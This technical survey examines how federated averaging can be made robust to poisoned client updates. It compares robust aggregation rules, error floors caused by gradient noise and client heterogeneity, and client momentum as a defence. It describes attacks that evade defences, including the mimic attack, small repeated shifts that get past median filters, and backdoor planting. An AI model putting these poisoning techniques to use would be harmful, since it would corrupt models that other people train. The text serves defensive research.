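# Gradient variance and client heterogeneity as limits on the robustness of federated averaging against poisoning

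## Federated averaging, poisoned updates and why honest clients disagree

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices or organisations. A central server holds the model, and the participants, called clients, send it changes to the model instead of their data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the bank WeBank among its applications. The standard training method, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who wanted to train on what people type and photograph without collecting it.

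The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot check the update directly. In a poisoning attack, a client sends an update built to damage the model. The natural defence is to distrust updates that look unlike the rest, but honest updates also differ from one another, and an attacker can hide a poisoned update within that variation.

### One round of federated averaging

Write $x$ for the model's parameters, which number in the millions for a real network. Each client $i$ has a loss $f_i(x)$, the model's average error on that client's data, and a gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A round then runs as follows, in the version that Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, write out:

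1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model $x_t$.
2. Each client copies the model and takes $K$ local steps. In each step it draws a data point or a small batch, computes the gradient there, and moves its copy a little way in the opposite direction.
3. Each client reports its update, the difference between its copy after $K$ steps and the model it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

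McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the amount of data it has. Most of the robustness proofs weight clients equally, as does everything below. With $K=1$, an update is a gradient times a step size, and much of the theory covers only this case.

In a toy example, the model is a single number $x$, and its loss on a data point $a$ is $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, so the gradient is $x-a$. Client A holds the points −2, 1 and 4, client B holds 1, 4 and 7, and client C holds 4, 7 and 10. Their averages are 1, 4 and 7, and the best model for all three together is $x=4$. Each client starts at $x=0$ and takes two local steps of size ½, using all its points in each step. Client B moves from 0 to 2 and then to 3, while client A ends at 0.75 and client C at 5.25. The average of the three updates is 3, which becomes the new model, and the next round brings it to 3.75.

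Suppose a fourth client can send any update $u$. The honest updates sum to 9, so the server computes $(9+u)/4$. Sending $u=-9$ holds the model at 0, and sending $u=-409$ moves it to −100. More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server takes any weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, one malicious client can make the result equal any vector by cancelling the other clients' contributions and adding its target. Plain averaging was nonetheless the only rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues found in deployed applications in 2021, because it is efficient.

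An update of −409 beside 0.75, 3 and 5.25 is easy to catch. A robust aggregation rule, which replaces the average with something like the median, would largely ignore it. Suppose the fourth client instead copies client A's update every round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) calls this the mimic attack. Under plain averaging, the model now settles at 3.25 instead of 4. Under the median (halfway between the two middle updates), it settles at 2.5, even further from 4. The server has no grounds for rejecting the fourth update, because an honest client sent the same one.

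### Who the attackers are and what they know

Researchers call malicious clients "Byzantine", a term from the study of faulty computer networks. Of the $n$ clients, at most $b$ are malicious, and $\delta = b/n$ is below one half. Most proofs assume that the attackers know the aggregation rule, see all the honest updates before sending their own, and coordinate. The server may know the limit $b$, but not which clients are malicious.

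The assumption that the set of malicious clients stays the same throughout training is important. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that if different clients may turn malicious in each round, a client's past behaviour is no guide to its present behaviour, and no method can converge. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot keep changing identities. Some switching is tolerable. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) give a method that nearly keeps the usual convergence rate when the set of malicious clients changes in about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ rounds, provided all clients draw on the same data distribution. Sampling can also change which clients take part in a round, and Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) stress in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that a server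 that samples only a few clients per round may draw a malicious majority by chance.

The server also has no clean data of its own. With a trusted dataset, it could score each update by whether it improves the model, but Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) set such methods aside in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* because servers often lack such data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that this work assumes far too powerful an attacker. Published attacks assume control of up to a quarter of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. The objection is fair when the goal is to forecast real damage, but it is weaker against the proofs, which are meant to establish what a server can guarantee when it knows nothing about the attack.

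A poisoned update can be any vector the attacker chooses. A client with poisoned training data still follows the protocol, but on bad data, such as spam emails labeled "non-spam", an example from *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). Data poisoning is therefore a weaker special case of the threat model above, because it can produce only the updates that some dataset would produce.

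### What training should reach

The target is the model that the honest clients would have trained by themselves. Writing $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of honest clients, the honest objective is their average loss,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} f_i(x).$$

Whatever data the malicious clients hold does not count. In the toy case $f$ has gradient $x-4$, and the target is 4.

Neural networks have loss surfaces with many valleys, and no practical method promises to find the deepest. Proofs promise something weaker, a point where the honest objective is nearly flat, and they measure failure by the squared length of its gradient, $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. A few terms recur:

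- A stationary point is one where $\nabla f(x)=0$, and an $\varepsilon$-stationary point is one where the expected squared gradient norm is at most $\varepsilon$.
- The objective is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved.
- It is $\mu$-strongly convex if it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$, so that it has exactly one minimum.
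- The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(f(x)-f^*)$ with $f^*$ the lowest value of $f$, is a weaker relative of strong convexity. Under it a small gradient still means a loss close to the minimum.

On this scale the mimic attack costs $(3.25-4)^2 \approx 0.56$ under plain averaging and $(2.5-4)^2 = 2.25$ under the median. Running more rounds does not lower either number. The part of the final error that stays however long training runs is the error floor, and most of the theory consists of bounds on it. (The toy loss is smooth and strongly convex with $L=\mu=1$, so the floor translates directly into excess loss, at half the squared gradient. For a neural network no such conversion to accuracy exists, which is one reason to want experiments as well as proofs.)

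### Two kinds of honest disagreement

Honest updates differ because each client uses only a random part of its data in each step. They would still differ if every client used all of its data, because the clients hold different data.

The first source is gradient noise. If $g_i(x)$ is the gradient that client $i$ computes on a randomly drawn point or batch, then $\sigma^2$ bounds its variance around that client's own full gradient:

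$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2 \quad\text{for every honest client } i.$$

The second is client heterogeneity, the mean squared distance between the honest clients' full gradients and their average. If $e_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)$ is the difference for client $i$, then $\zeta^2$ bounds the mean of its squared length:

$$\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|e_i(x)\|^2\le\zeta^2.$$

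Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) call the two quantities inner and outer variation in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*. Heterogeneity is normal in federated learning because each client's data come from a narrow source, such as what one person typed on a phone. McMahan and colleagues define the setting partly by the fact that no single user's data represent the population.

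Both can be computed by hand for clients A, B and C. If client B draws one of its three points at random, its gradient is $x-1$, $x-4$ or $x-7$, while its full gradient is $x-4$. The deviations are 3, 0 and −3, and their mean square is $(9+0+9)/3=6$. The same calculation for clients A and C also gives 6, so $\sigma^2=6$. The three clients' full gradients are $x-1$, $x-4$ and $x-7$, and their average is $x-4$. The deviations are again 3, 0 and −3, so the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ is also 6. The mean squared distance between a one-point gradient from a random honest client and the gradient of the honest objective is therefore $6+6=12$.

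Averaging over more data reduces only one half of that 12, the sampling noise. A client that averages $m$ independent draws cuts its noise from 6 to $6/m$, and one that uses all its data cuts it to zero. The other 6 comes from differences between clients' data and stays the same. Karimireddy and colleagues remark in their bucketing paper that larger batches do not make gradients from different data any more alike.

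The same nine points can also be divided so that one client has −2, 4 and 10 and each of the other two has 1, 4 and 7. Every client now has average 4, so $\zeta^2=0$. The noise is 24 for the first client and 6 for each of the others, an average of 12. One-point gradients are as spread out as before, but here the whole spread disappears once clients report full gradients. All three honest reports are then identical, so any attacker who deviates is exposed. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) states more generally that malicious clients cannot deviate without standing out when heterogeneity is zero. In the toy case, though, this holds only once full gradients have removed the noise.

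Some differences between clients count as either heterogeneity or noise, depending on how a paper defines a client's full gradient. Wu and colleagues give each client a fixed set of points, so differences between the clients' averages count toward $\zeta^2$ even if they arose by chance, as they would if A, B and C had drawn their nine points from one common population. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead let clients draw fresh data every round. In their linear-regression analysis, the chance differences shrink in proportion to one over the batch size, and what remains is the difference between the true relationships that generate the clients' data.

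A second choice is the form of the bound. A single $\zeta^2$ that holds at every $x$ is a strong assumption, and Ruan and colleagues note that it fails even in simple least-squares regression. Take two clients with losses $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac32x^2$. Both have the same best model, $x=0$, but the gap between their gradients, $x$ and $3x$, grows without limit as $x$ grows. Many recent papers therefore bound the spread by $\zeta^2+B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, where the growth coefficient $B^2$ lets the bound increase with the average gradient. Here the average gradient is $2x$ and the spread is $x^2$, which gives $\zeta^2=0$ and $B^2=\tfrac14$. For clients A, B and C, whose losses all have the same curvature, $B^2=0$.

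An attacker can hide behind either kind of disagreement, but one hides it for longer than the other. Under the second way of dealing out the points, with one-point gradients and the model near 4, honest clients report values such as 3, 0 and −3 (and occasionally 6 or −6), while a malicious client reports 3 every time. The server can't identify the malicious client from any single round, yet that client pushes the model downward in every round. Dorfman and colleagues put the bias that attackers can hide in this way at order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ per round. A server that averaged each client's reports over many rounds would catch the attacker, because the honest clients' averages would be near zero while the attacker's stayed at 3. This is why Otsuka and colleagues hold that robustness requires both a robust aggregation rule and variance reduction, meaning any technique that makes a client's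 gradient estimate less noisy by using more than its newest sample. Local steps also help, since an update after $K$ steps is roughly an average of $K$ noisy gradients, but they let the clients' models drift apart.

The same defence fails under the original division of the data. At $x=4$ the full gradient of client A, which is honest, is $4-1=3$. A malicious client that reports 3 in every round has the same record as client A. Toso and colleagues describe the server's task as telling honest heterogeneity from an attack without knowing who is honest, and in this example observing more rounds does not help the server do that.

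The toy case suggests that we can remove the part of the error floor caused by noise, but not the part caused by heterogeneity. But it has only one parameter, four clients and a hand-picked attack. For real aggregation rules, and for federated averaging with its local steps, we still need to determine how much of the remaining error comes from $\sigma^2$, how much comes from $\zeta^2$, and which of the two a better method can remove.

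## How the spread of honest updates bounds the error of one aggregation

In a single round, a robust aggregation rule estimates the average of the honest updates from a set that includes malicious ones, and no rule is exact on every input. For the rules below, the largest squared error an attacker can cause is the spread of the honest updates around their average, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule.

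### Five robust aggregation rules

In the first round of the toy example, the honest clients send 0.75, 3 and 5.25, which average 3, and the malicious client sends −409.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate separately. Here it gives 1.875, halfway between 0.75 and 3.
- The trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other $n-2b$. With $b=1$ it averages 0.75 and 3, which also gives 1.875.
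- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. On a line it coincides with the ordinary median, but in higher dimensions it treats each update as a whole instead of coordinate by coordinate.
- Krum returns one of the submitted updates, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. In the variant that most proofs use, each update has $n-b$ neighbours, counting itself. Here Krum returns 3, which is exactly right, but only because one honest client happens to sit at the average.
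- Centered clipping starts from a guess $v$ at the average, shortens every difference $x_i-v$ that is longer than a radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and adds the average of the differences to $v$. With $v=0$ and $\tau=6$, the −409 counts as −6 and the result is 0.75.

All five land within 2.25 of the honest average.

### The robustness coefficient

To compare such rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. A rule $F$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any subset $S$ of $n-b$ of them with average $\bar x_S$,

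$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server does not know which $n-b$ clients are honest.

If all the honest updates are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and the rule must return their common value whatever the malicious clients send. If the honest updates differ, the inequality allows an error proportional to their spread. In the toy round, the honest spread is 3.375 and the median's squared error is about 1.27, so the ratio is 0.375. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the largest such ratio over all possible inputs.

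Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the geometric median. Shift all the vectors so that the gradient of the honest objective sits at the origin. Let $z_i$ be the shifted updates and $z^*$ their geometric median. By the triangle inequality, $\|z^*-z_i\|\ge\|z^*\|-\|z_i\|$, which is the useful form for honest clients, and $\|z^*-z_i\|\ge\|z_i\|-\|z^*\|$, which is the useful form for malicious ones. Adding up all $n$ inequalities gives

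$$\sum_{i}\|z^*-z_i\|\;\ge\;(n-2b)\,\|z^*\|+\sum_{\text{malicious}}\|z_i\|-\sum_{\text{honest}}\|z_i\| .$$

The geometric median minimises the total distance to the updates, so the left-hand side is at most the total distance from the origin, $\sum_i\|z_i\|$. The malicious terms then cancel, which is why the attacker gains nothing by going further out. What remains is $(n-2b)\|z^*\|\le 2\sum_{\text{honest}}\|z_i\|$, or

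$$\|z^*\|\;\le\; C\cdot\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{\text{honest}}\|z_i\|,\qquad C=\frac{2-2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Now square both sides and take expectations. The sampling noise averages to zero, so the cross term between noise and heterogeneity vanishes and the two squared parts simply add:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{geometric median}-\nabla f(x)\|^2\;\le\;C^2\,(\sigma^2+\zeta^2).$$

With one malicious client in five, $C=1.6/0.6\approx2.67$ and $C^2\approx7.1$. If the noise is 0.9 and the heterogeneity 0.1, the squared error is at most 7.1, and removing all the noise lowers this limit to 0.71. If the noise is 0.1 and the heterogeneity 0.9, removing the noise lowers the limit only to 6.4. Variance reduction in a single round therefore lowers the limit more when noise makes up more of the spread.

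### How the rules compare

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, collect the known bounds on this coefficient, which they write as $\rho\delta$. Most of them come from Allouah and colleagues. With $r=\delta/(1-2\delta)$, they are:

| Rule | Bound on κ | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
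| Krum | $6(1+r)$ | 6.06 | 6.75 | 8.00 |
| Geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 4.08 | 5.06 | 7.11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 4.08 | 5.06 | 7.11 |
| Trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.67 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | $r$ | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.333 |

The last row is the lower bound $\kappa\ge b/(n-2b)$, which Allouah and colleagues prove with an example. Suppose nine clients send 0, one sends 1, and the server knows that at most one is malicious. If the client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest updates are all 0, so the rule must return 0. But the malicious client may instead be one of the nine that sent 0. The honest updates are then eight zeros and a one, with average 1/9 and spread 8/81. The rule still returns 0 because its input is the same, so its squared error is 1/81, one eighth of the spread.

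The other rows are upper bounds, and the true coefficients can be smaller. A short calculation gives a tighter bound for the coordinate-wise median. At least half of the values in a coordinate lie at or above the median, so at least $n/2-b$ honest values do. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how many values can lie far to one side of their average, then gives $\kappa\le n/(n-2b)$. At $\delta=0.1$ this is 1.25 instead of 5.06. The trimmed mean still has the better guarantee there, but most of the sixfold gap in the table comes from the looseness of the median's bound.

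The more important difference is that the trimmed mean's coefficient goes to zero with $\delta$, because a rule that discards only a few values is nearly the plain average. Allouah and colleagues show that the coefficients of Krum and the two medians are each at least 1/3 even with a single malicious client, however many honest ones there are. In their example, half the honest clients send −1 and half send +1 (or nearly half, if their number is odd). The malicious client sends +1, and all three rules return +1, although the honest average is about 0.

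Centered clipping is harder to compare with other rules. Shi and colleagues prove $\kappa\le18\sqrt2\,\delta\sqrt{n-b}$, a bound that is about 24 for 100 clients at $\delta=0.1$ and grows with the number of clients. Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proved an error of order $\delta$ times the variance of the honest updates, for $\delta$ up to 0.1, but only if the server sets the radius $\tau$ to suit that variance. The server does not know this variance, which changes during training. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues say that how to set the radius automatically is an important open question, though simple settings worked well in their experiments.

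### Why more clients do not help

When $\delta$ is small, the limit $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ is close to $\delta$. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an error of this order, $\delta$ times the spread, as information-theoretically optimal for estimating an average from partly corrupted data. More computation can't improve on it, because the server can't tell two possible situations apart.

The limit also does not fall as the number of clients grows. With 1,000 clients, 100 sending 1 and 900 sending 0, the same argument gives the same 0.125. By contrast, when all clients are honest, the plain average of $N$ updates has noise $\sigma^2/N$, so with $\sigma^2=0.9$ and identical data its squared error is 0.01 for 90 clients and 0.001 for 900. With a tenth of the clients malicious, the trimmed mean's guarantee is about $0.84\times0.9\approx0.76$ in both cases.

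Shi and colleagues trace this to the right-hand side of the definition, which contains the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Recruiting more clients of the same kind does not change that average. To lower it, the server has to make each update less noisy or make the updates more alike before filtering them.

### Averaging before filtering

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, is the simpler of two ways to make the updates more alike. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging $s$ updates divides their variance by $s$. Because the shuffle mixes clients at random, this reduces the variance from differences in their data as well as from noise. But one malicious update corrupts its bucket's average, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs can rise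 from $\delta$ to $s\delta$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with a suitable $s$, both Krum and the geometric median reach an error of order $\delta$ times the spread, though their theorem does not give the constants.

Nearest-neighbor mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, involves no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-b$ nearest updates, itself included, and then applies the rule. It works because any two groups of $n-b$ clients share all but at most $b$ members. An honest client's neighbourhood is therefore almost the honest set, and any malicious update that gets into it has to be close by. Allouah and colleagues show that the spread left after mixing, plus the squared shift that mixing causes in the honest average, is at most $8b/(n-b)$ times the original spread. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ then has, after mixing, a coefficient

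$$\kappa'\;\le\;\frac{8b}{n-b}\,(\kappa+1).$$

If $\kappa$ is a constant, $\kappa'$ is of order $\delta$, which is the best possible order. At $\delta=0.1$, however, the factor in front is $8/9$, and adding 1 to $\kappa$ more than uses up the saving:

| Bound on κ at δ = 0.1 | Rule alone | Buckets of two | Nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.75 | 4.00 | 6.89 |
| Either median | 5.06 | 3.56 | 5.39 |
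| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 1.33 | 1.64 |

(The bucketing column takes each rule's bound at a malicious share of 0.2 and halves it. It holds on average over shuffles, and it leaves out a small correction for honest updates that share a bucket with a malicious one.)

At this share of attackers, mixing improves none of the guarantees, because its formula gives a better bound only for rules whose $\kappa$ is above 8. From $\delta=1/9$ upward, it improves no rule's bound. Bucketing lowers the bounds for Krum and the medians by 30 to 40 per cent, but the trimmed mean on its own still has a better bound. The claimed gain from mixing is in order of magnitude, which helps when attackers are rare. At $\delta=0.01$, for example, mixing lowers the median's bound from 4.08 to 0.41.

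Mixing can work well even when its bound is poor. In the split between −1 and +1, suppose four honest clients are at −1, and five honest clients and one malicious client are at +1. The median is 1, the honest average is 1/9, and the squared error is 0.8 times the spread. Mixing moves the updates at +1 to 1/3 and those at −1 to 1/9. The median is now 1/3, and the squared error drops to 0.05 times the original spread. When Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on very uneven data with 17 clients, four of them malicious, mixing raised the coordinate-wise median's worst accuracy over five attacks from 19% to 75%, and Krum's from 10% to 70%. Yet for that share of attackers, the formula raises the median's bound from 8.3 to 23. The gain at $\delta=0.1$ is therefore probably real on typical inputs, but nobody has shown it for the worst input by this route. Allouah and colleagues suspect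 that explaining how much mixing helped the trimmed mean would require an average-case analysis.

Bucketing reached 43% with the median and 36% with Krum in the same test. They object that its guarantee depends on the shuffle. In the example with −1 and +1, an unlucky shuffle pairs equal values, so nothing averages out and the median of the buckets is still 1. This randomness remains even if every client computes its full gradient. Mixing takes more computation because the server has to compare all pairs of updates, while bucketing adds almost none.

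### The price when nobody attacks

Median-like rules make errors even when every client is honest. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which all clients draw from the same distribution. Each client sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the number of clients is odd. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are.

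The other example has a single peak and a long tail. The updates follow the density $3x^{-4}$ for $x\ge1$, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Half of the probability lies below $2^{1/3}\approx1.26$, so with many clients the median approaches that value, about 0.24 below the mean. The few large values in the tail contribute much of the mean, but their size does not affect the median. Karimireddy and colleagues use such examples to prove that, on some simple convex problems, ordinary training converges while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all miss the optimum, for any number of clients and with no attacker.

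How much this matters depends on the shape of the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the rules adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to Gaussian and so roughly symmetric. They warn against using the rules with small batches, imbalanced data or language tasks.

It also matters whether the disagreement is noise at all. If each client averages $m$ of the ±1 draws before reporting, the spread falls to $1/m$ and the median's squared error is at most $1/m$. In the bucketing paper the same numbers appear as heterogeneity, with half the clients permanently holding +1 and the other half −1. Averaging within a client then changes nothing. (The same authors also saw the effect in training, on a digit dataset with some digits much rarer than others.)

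Wu and colleagues point out that the geometric median of honest gradients is a biased estimate even if each gradient is unbiased. They trained a small neural network on handwritten digits divided evenly among 50 clients, all honest. With one-point gradients, the geometric median reached 92.3% accuracy, against 97.0% for plain averaging. This gap of 4.7 points shrank to 0.6 with batches of 50, and to 0.2 with SAGA, a variance-reduction method that corrects each new gradient using stored older ones. Gradient noise therefore accounted for most of the accuracy lost by using the geometric median in this test, in which the clients' data were probably quite similar.

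*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) argues that uneven data can hurt accuracy even if the server removes exactly the malicious clients. The remaining clients may hold too few examples of some labels, and weighting them equally can then make the model less accurate. The paper proposes learning the weights during training. This is an objection to the honest average as a target, so even a rule with $\kappa=0$ would not address it.

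### Total variance and the largest variance in one direction

The spread in the definition of $\kappa$ is the sum of the variances in all $d$ coordinates of the model, so the guarantee can be very weak for a large model, even if the rule has the lowest possible $\kappa$.

Suppose honest updates have a variance of 1 in each of a million coordinates, independently. A typical honest update is then about 1,000 from the average. A malicious client sends the honest average plus 0.5 in every coordinate. Each coordinate looks ordinary, at half a standard deviation from the average, and the whole update is only 500 from the average, closer than a typical honest update. But the malicious update stands out in the direction where all coordinates increase equally. It is 500 from the average in that direction, while honest updates have a standard deviation of 1.

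Spectral filters look for this pattern. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes the updates that lie furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually high variance. If a share $\delta$ of the updates sits at distance $D$ in some direction, it moves the average by about $\delta D$ but adds about $\delta D^2$ to the variance in that direction. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep $\delta D^2$ comparable to $\lambda$, the largest variance that honest updates have in any direction. The squared error is then about $\delta^2D^2$, or $\delta\lambda$. The bounds in terms of $\kappa$ give, at best, $\delta$ times the total variance.

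In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) classify aggregation rules by how their error bounds, relative to $\sqrt\lambda$, depend on $d$. The bounds grow with $\sqrt d$ for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, but do not depend on $d$ for spectral filters. The difference matters because, they say, modern models typically have more than $2^{30}$ parameters. They cite a recent attack that exploited the error that the looser bounds allow to do extensive damage in federated learning.

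Replacing the total variance with the largest variance along any one direction shrinks the spread in the bound by the full factor of $d$ only when there are a great many clients. The updates of 90 honest clients can vary in at most 89 independent directions, so the largest variance is at least 1/89 of the total and the spread shrinks by a factor of 89 at most, however large the model is. The gain also depends on how the clients disagree. Independent noise spreads over many directions, which makes the spectral bound much tighter. If the clients instead fall into two camps that differ along a single direction, the largest variance is nearly the total and the spectral bound is hardly any tighter.

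Until recently, spectral filters were impractical. Earlier versions took time at least proportional to $nd^2$, and the server had to know the variance of clean updates in advance to set a threshold. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, RandEigen, finds the dominant direction with a fast randomized method and replaces the threshold with a check on whether the largest variance has stopped falling. Its running time is close to proportional to $nd$, the size of the input. It was more than 300 times faster than the earlier filter for vectors with over 8,000 coordinates, and it lowered accuracy by at most two points without an attack.

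The proof covers only malicious shares below 1/12, so it does not apply to the $\delta=0.1$ used in the tables above, although the method still worked at 0.2 in experiments. Lee and colleagues also warn that bounding each step's bias does not rule out attacks that keep this bias small at every step but still damage the model over a whole training run.

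## Proofs on gradient noise: the floor for filters without memory, and how momentum removes it

An attack whose small effects in each round add up over training can go undetected even when clients' data do not differ. Most of the results below therefore assume that all clients draw on the same data, so that $\zeta^2=0$ and honest updates differ only through gradient noise.

### A small shift repeated every round

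Suppose the true gradient is a single number $g$, honest gradients follow a normal distribution around it with standard deviation 1, and the server takes the median over a large number of clients. A fifth of the clients are malicious, and each sends $g-0.5$. This value is not suspicious, because about 31% of honest gradients are even lower, but it still shifts the median. Half of all values lie below the median. Malicious clients supply a fifth of all values, so honest clients supply the other three tenths, which puts the median at $g-0.32$.

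A shift of 0.32 is small next to noise of 1, but it always has the same sign, while the noise changes sign from round to round and mostly cancels out. Where the loss is a steady slope, 100 rounds with a step size of 0.01 leave the model 0.32 away from where it would otherwise be, and 1,000 rounds leave it 3.2 away. Where the loss curves, the model stops improving once $g$ has fallen to 0.32, because the median is then zero, so the squared gradient stays at about 0.10 however long training runs.

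*A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced an attack built on this idea. Limited changes to many parameters got past all the defences of the time and could disrupt training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour the attacker can trigger later. *Fall of Empires* (2019) explains why bounding the aggregate's distance from the true gradient is not enough. If the true gradient is shorter than that distance, the aggregate can point the opposite way, and the model then moves uphill. In the example, this happens whenever $g$ is between 0 and 0.32. The paper uses this attack to break the coordinate-wise median and Krum. It calls the attack inner-product manipulation, because the inner product of two vectors is negative when they point in opposing directions.

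### The floor for methods that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in *Learning from History* that a better filter cannot solve this problem on its own. Their theorem covers every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the updates among the clients in each round, with a new shuffle every time. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all qualify when the server applies them to each round's gradients. So does a server that averages its own past aggregates, since those do not depend on who sent what either. For any such method there is a $\mu$-strongly convex problem on which the model $\tilde x_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

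$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde x_t)]-f^*\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, and it grows without limit as the curvature $\mu$ goes to zero.

The proof constructs two situations that the server cannot tell apart. Each client's gradient is $x-a$, where $a$ is random, so the best model is the mean of $a$.

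- In the all-honest case, $a$ is 10/3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1/3 and its variance is $\tfrac{100}{9}\cdot0.1-\tfrac19=1$.
- In the attacked case, $a$ is always 0 for honest clients, so the best model is 0. The malicious clients send gradients with $a=10/3$, and each round they choose how many of them do so by imitating the all-honest case.

With 1,000 clients, the value 10/3 appears about 100 times per round in the all-honest case, give or take 10. A group of 150 malicious clients can match that count in practically every round. The server then receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so a permutation-invariant method must give the same answer. Any answer is at least 1/6 away from at least one of 1/3 and 0, which adds at least $\tfrac12(1/6)^2\approx0.014$ to the loss in one of the two cases.

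In the general proof, the rare value has probability $\delta/6$, which is low enough that the malicious clients can match the count in all $t$ rounds with probability at least one half. This requires the number of malicious clients, $\delta n$, to be at least $4(1+\log t)$, which means at least 41 for 10,000 rounds. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover experiments of that length with five or ten attackers, which are common in this field.

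Recording which client sent each value makes it possible to tell the two cases apart. After 100 rounds of the all-honest case, every client's average value of $a$ is near 1/3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the attacked case, 850 clients average exactly 0, and the other 150, who take turns sending 10/3 in about two rounds out of three, average near 2.2. The median of these averages is about 1/3 in the all-honest case and 0 in the attacked case, both correct. The malicious clients could send smaller values, but to blend in they would have to keep their averages within the spread of the honest averages, which keeps shrinking as the rounds continue.

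Two earlier methods, ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD, tracked statistics for each client and excluded clients whose record looked suspicious. Karimireddy and colleagues object that ByzantineSGD works only for convex problems. SafeguardSGD assumes that the noise in honest gradients never exceeds a fixed size, which rules out even Gaussian noise. It also excludes suspected clients either permanently, which is risky if the suspicion is wrong, or until the list of suspects is next reset, which makes the result sensitive to how often that happens.

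### Client momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution excludes nobody. Each client averages its own gradients over time, and the server filters the averages. A round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to all clients.
2. Each honest client $i$ computes a stochastic gradient $g_i^t$ and updates its momentum, $m_i^t=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^t$.
3. It sends $m_i^t$ instead of $g_i^t$. Malicious clients send whatever they like.
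4. The server applies a robust aggregation rule to the momenta and moves the model by $-\eta$ times the result, where $\eta$ is the step size.

A gradient that is $s$ rounds old has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^s$. At $\beta=0.99$ the momentum is roughly an average over the last 100 rounds. The weights add up to one, so a shift that a client repeats in every round keeps its full size. Independent noise does not. Its variance shrinks by the factor

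$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots)=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

For noise with an initial standard deviation of 1 and a constant shift of 0.5, this gives:

| β | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Shift of 0.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0050 | 0.071 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.00050 | 0.022 | 22 |

At $\beta=0.99$, a malicious client must cut its shift from 0.5 to 0.035 to stay half a standard deviation from the honest average. In the median example, this lowers the squared gradient at which training stops from 0.10 to 0.0005.

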